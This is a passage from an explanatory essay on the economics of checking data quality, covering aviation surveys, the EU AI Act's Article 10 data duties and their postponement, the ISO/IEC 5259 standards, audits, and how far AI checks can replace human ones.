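This applies the break-even principle by giving the strictest protection to the values that could do the most harm. Integrity here means that nobody has lost or altered a value since its origin. A surveyor's mistake can pass through every later step unchanged, so the original measurement needs its own check.

Aviation can afford to check its data carefully partly because many flights share the same data. If a runway has 100,000 landings a year, a $10,000 survey costs 10 cents per landing over the first year, and less if the survey is used for longer. When a benefits office checks where a family lives, the check helps only that family's case. Airlines also bear much of the cost of a crash, and investigators are likely to find the error that caused it.

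The method would be harder to copy for an internal wiki. An airport has to report a planned change to its runway, but a refunds team that starts using an old database may not realise that anyone needs to know. Even in aviation, a new issue date does not mean that someone has remeasured every runway in the past month.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will legally require developers of high-risk systems to do some data checking. These systems include many used in hiring and public benefits (Annex III) and safety components of products such as medical devices (Annex I). Developers will have to manage how they collect, label, clean and update training and testing data, consider where it came from, identify gaps and look for harmful biases.

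*Article 10* requires data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and representative enough for it. The data must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's web page for the article includes a summary, which is not legally binding and gives the requirement that data be free of errors without this qualification.

The qualification "best extent possible" is sensible, since nobody could guarantee that millions of labels are all correct. But it does not set an acceptable error rate or mention cost. A developer might argue that a 1% error rate is as good as possible, while a regulator might reply that another round of relabelling would have reduced it to 0.2%. Read literally, the phrase could require checks that cost far more than the harm they prevent. Because the duty is linked to the system's purpose, it can also be read more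 reasonably, as requiring cleaner data for a medical device than for a tool that sorts job applications by date.

Article 10 mainly concerns the data used to build a model, not the registers and sensor readings that a finished system uses. For example, perfect training data would not have corrected HMRC's records when they were missing a return flight. Other parts of the Act cover security and input data that a system's users control.

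None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Tying the exemption to design is a weak rule for data quality because a system's data can go out of date while its design stays the same.

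Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standard on data sets, prEN 18284, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes plans for measures of correctness, completeness and representativeness. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who leads the working group, outlined a draft that also covered poisoned data and the maintenance and retirement of data sets. Davenport asked for more help with governance and the life cycle of data, the areas where the interview studies found nobody in charge.

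### What the ISO/IEC 5259 standards add

Companies can already use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), became a European standard in May 2025. It defines measures for properties such as accuracy, completeness, currency and traceability, and explains how to report them. Part 3, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), sets requirements for a data quality management system. Part 4 includes a process for labelling training data, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Part 5 is for an organisation's leaders, who can assign responsibility across teams. ISO (2025) calls data quality "a shared responsibility".

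Shared measures make data quality easier to specify in a contract. A hospital could require that no more than 0.5% of labels be wrong in a random sample of 2,000, and the supplier would know how the hospital would count the errors. The hospital still has to choose the limit, because the acceptable rate depends on the harm an error would do. Part 3 costs 159 Swiss francs, far less than the cost of the staff time needed to follow it.

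A certificate can show that a company has a process for checking data, but it doesn't prove that the data are right. Participants in McCormack and colleagues' study said that existing audits focused more on whether documents existed than on how good they were. Some auditors discussed problems with the companies paying them for the audit before writing the official report. An independent check of a few hundred records would be better evidence of data quality than another page of documentation.

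### Will AI make checking cheap enough?

If AI could do the $5 check for one cent, the break-even harm would fall from $625 to $1.25, and checking even parcel addresses would be worth the money. AI can also make comparisons that were previously too laborious. HMRC dropped its check of pay records partly because it thought the work was too complicated for temporary staff, but software might have handled it.

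Large models can tolerate some errors in their training data, so some people also argue that the data need less checking. One practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues that lower-quality images could make a model "better and robust enough" to cope with bad ones. If a model learns from 100 similar scans and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, most of the labels will almost certainly be right. But if all the wrong labels come from one hospital, the model may learn that hospital's mistake. Tolerating errors in training also doesn't help when a system later looks up a wrong record. For example, a program that calculates a child's dose from one recorded weight has no other measurements to offset an error in it.

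However, systems that act without human review make more decisions and lose the check that staff provided as they worked. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1% of them rely on a wrong record, and staff notice half of these in time. That leaves 500 harmful decisions. The company then lets agents make a million decisions without review, but adds an AI check that finds 90% of the wrong records. The number of harmful decisions doubles to 1,000, even though the company now catches a much larger share of the errors. To keep the number at 500, the AI check would have to find 95%.

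Whether AI makes data checking cheaper depends on what kind of errors remain. AI can cheaply find a record that contradicts another one, such as a file that lists a naval facility where a public map shows a school. When the only available record is wrong, someone has to check it another way, for example by weighing a child again, telephoning a family or asking a refunds team. AI does little to lower the cost of these checks. One participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study insisted that "we cannot automate everything", and others worried about models being trained on, and used to check, data that models had produced.

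There is therefore a strong case for using cheap AI checks, but not for relying on them alone. A company that replaced a $5 human check with a one-cent AI check on 100,000 records would save $499,000, enough for 4,990 outside checks at $100 each. It could use these for decisions that it cannot reverse. But if other people bear most of the harm from errors, the company has a financial reason to keep the savings instead.
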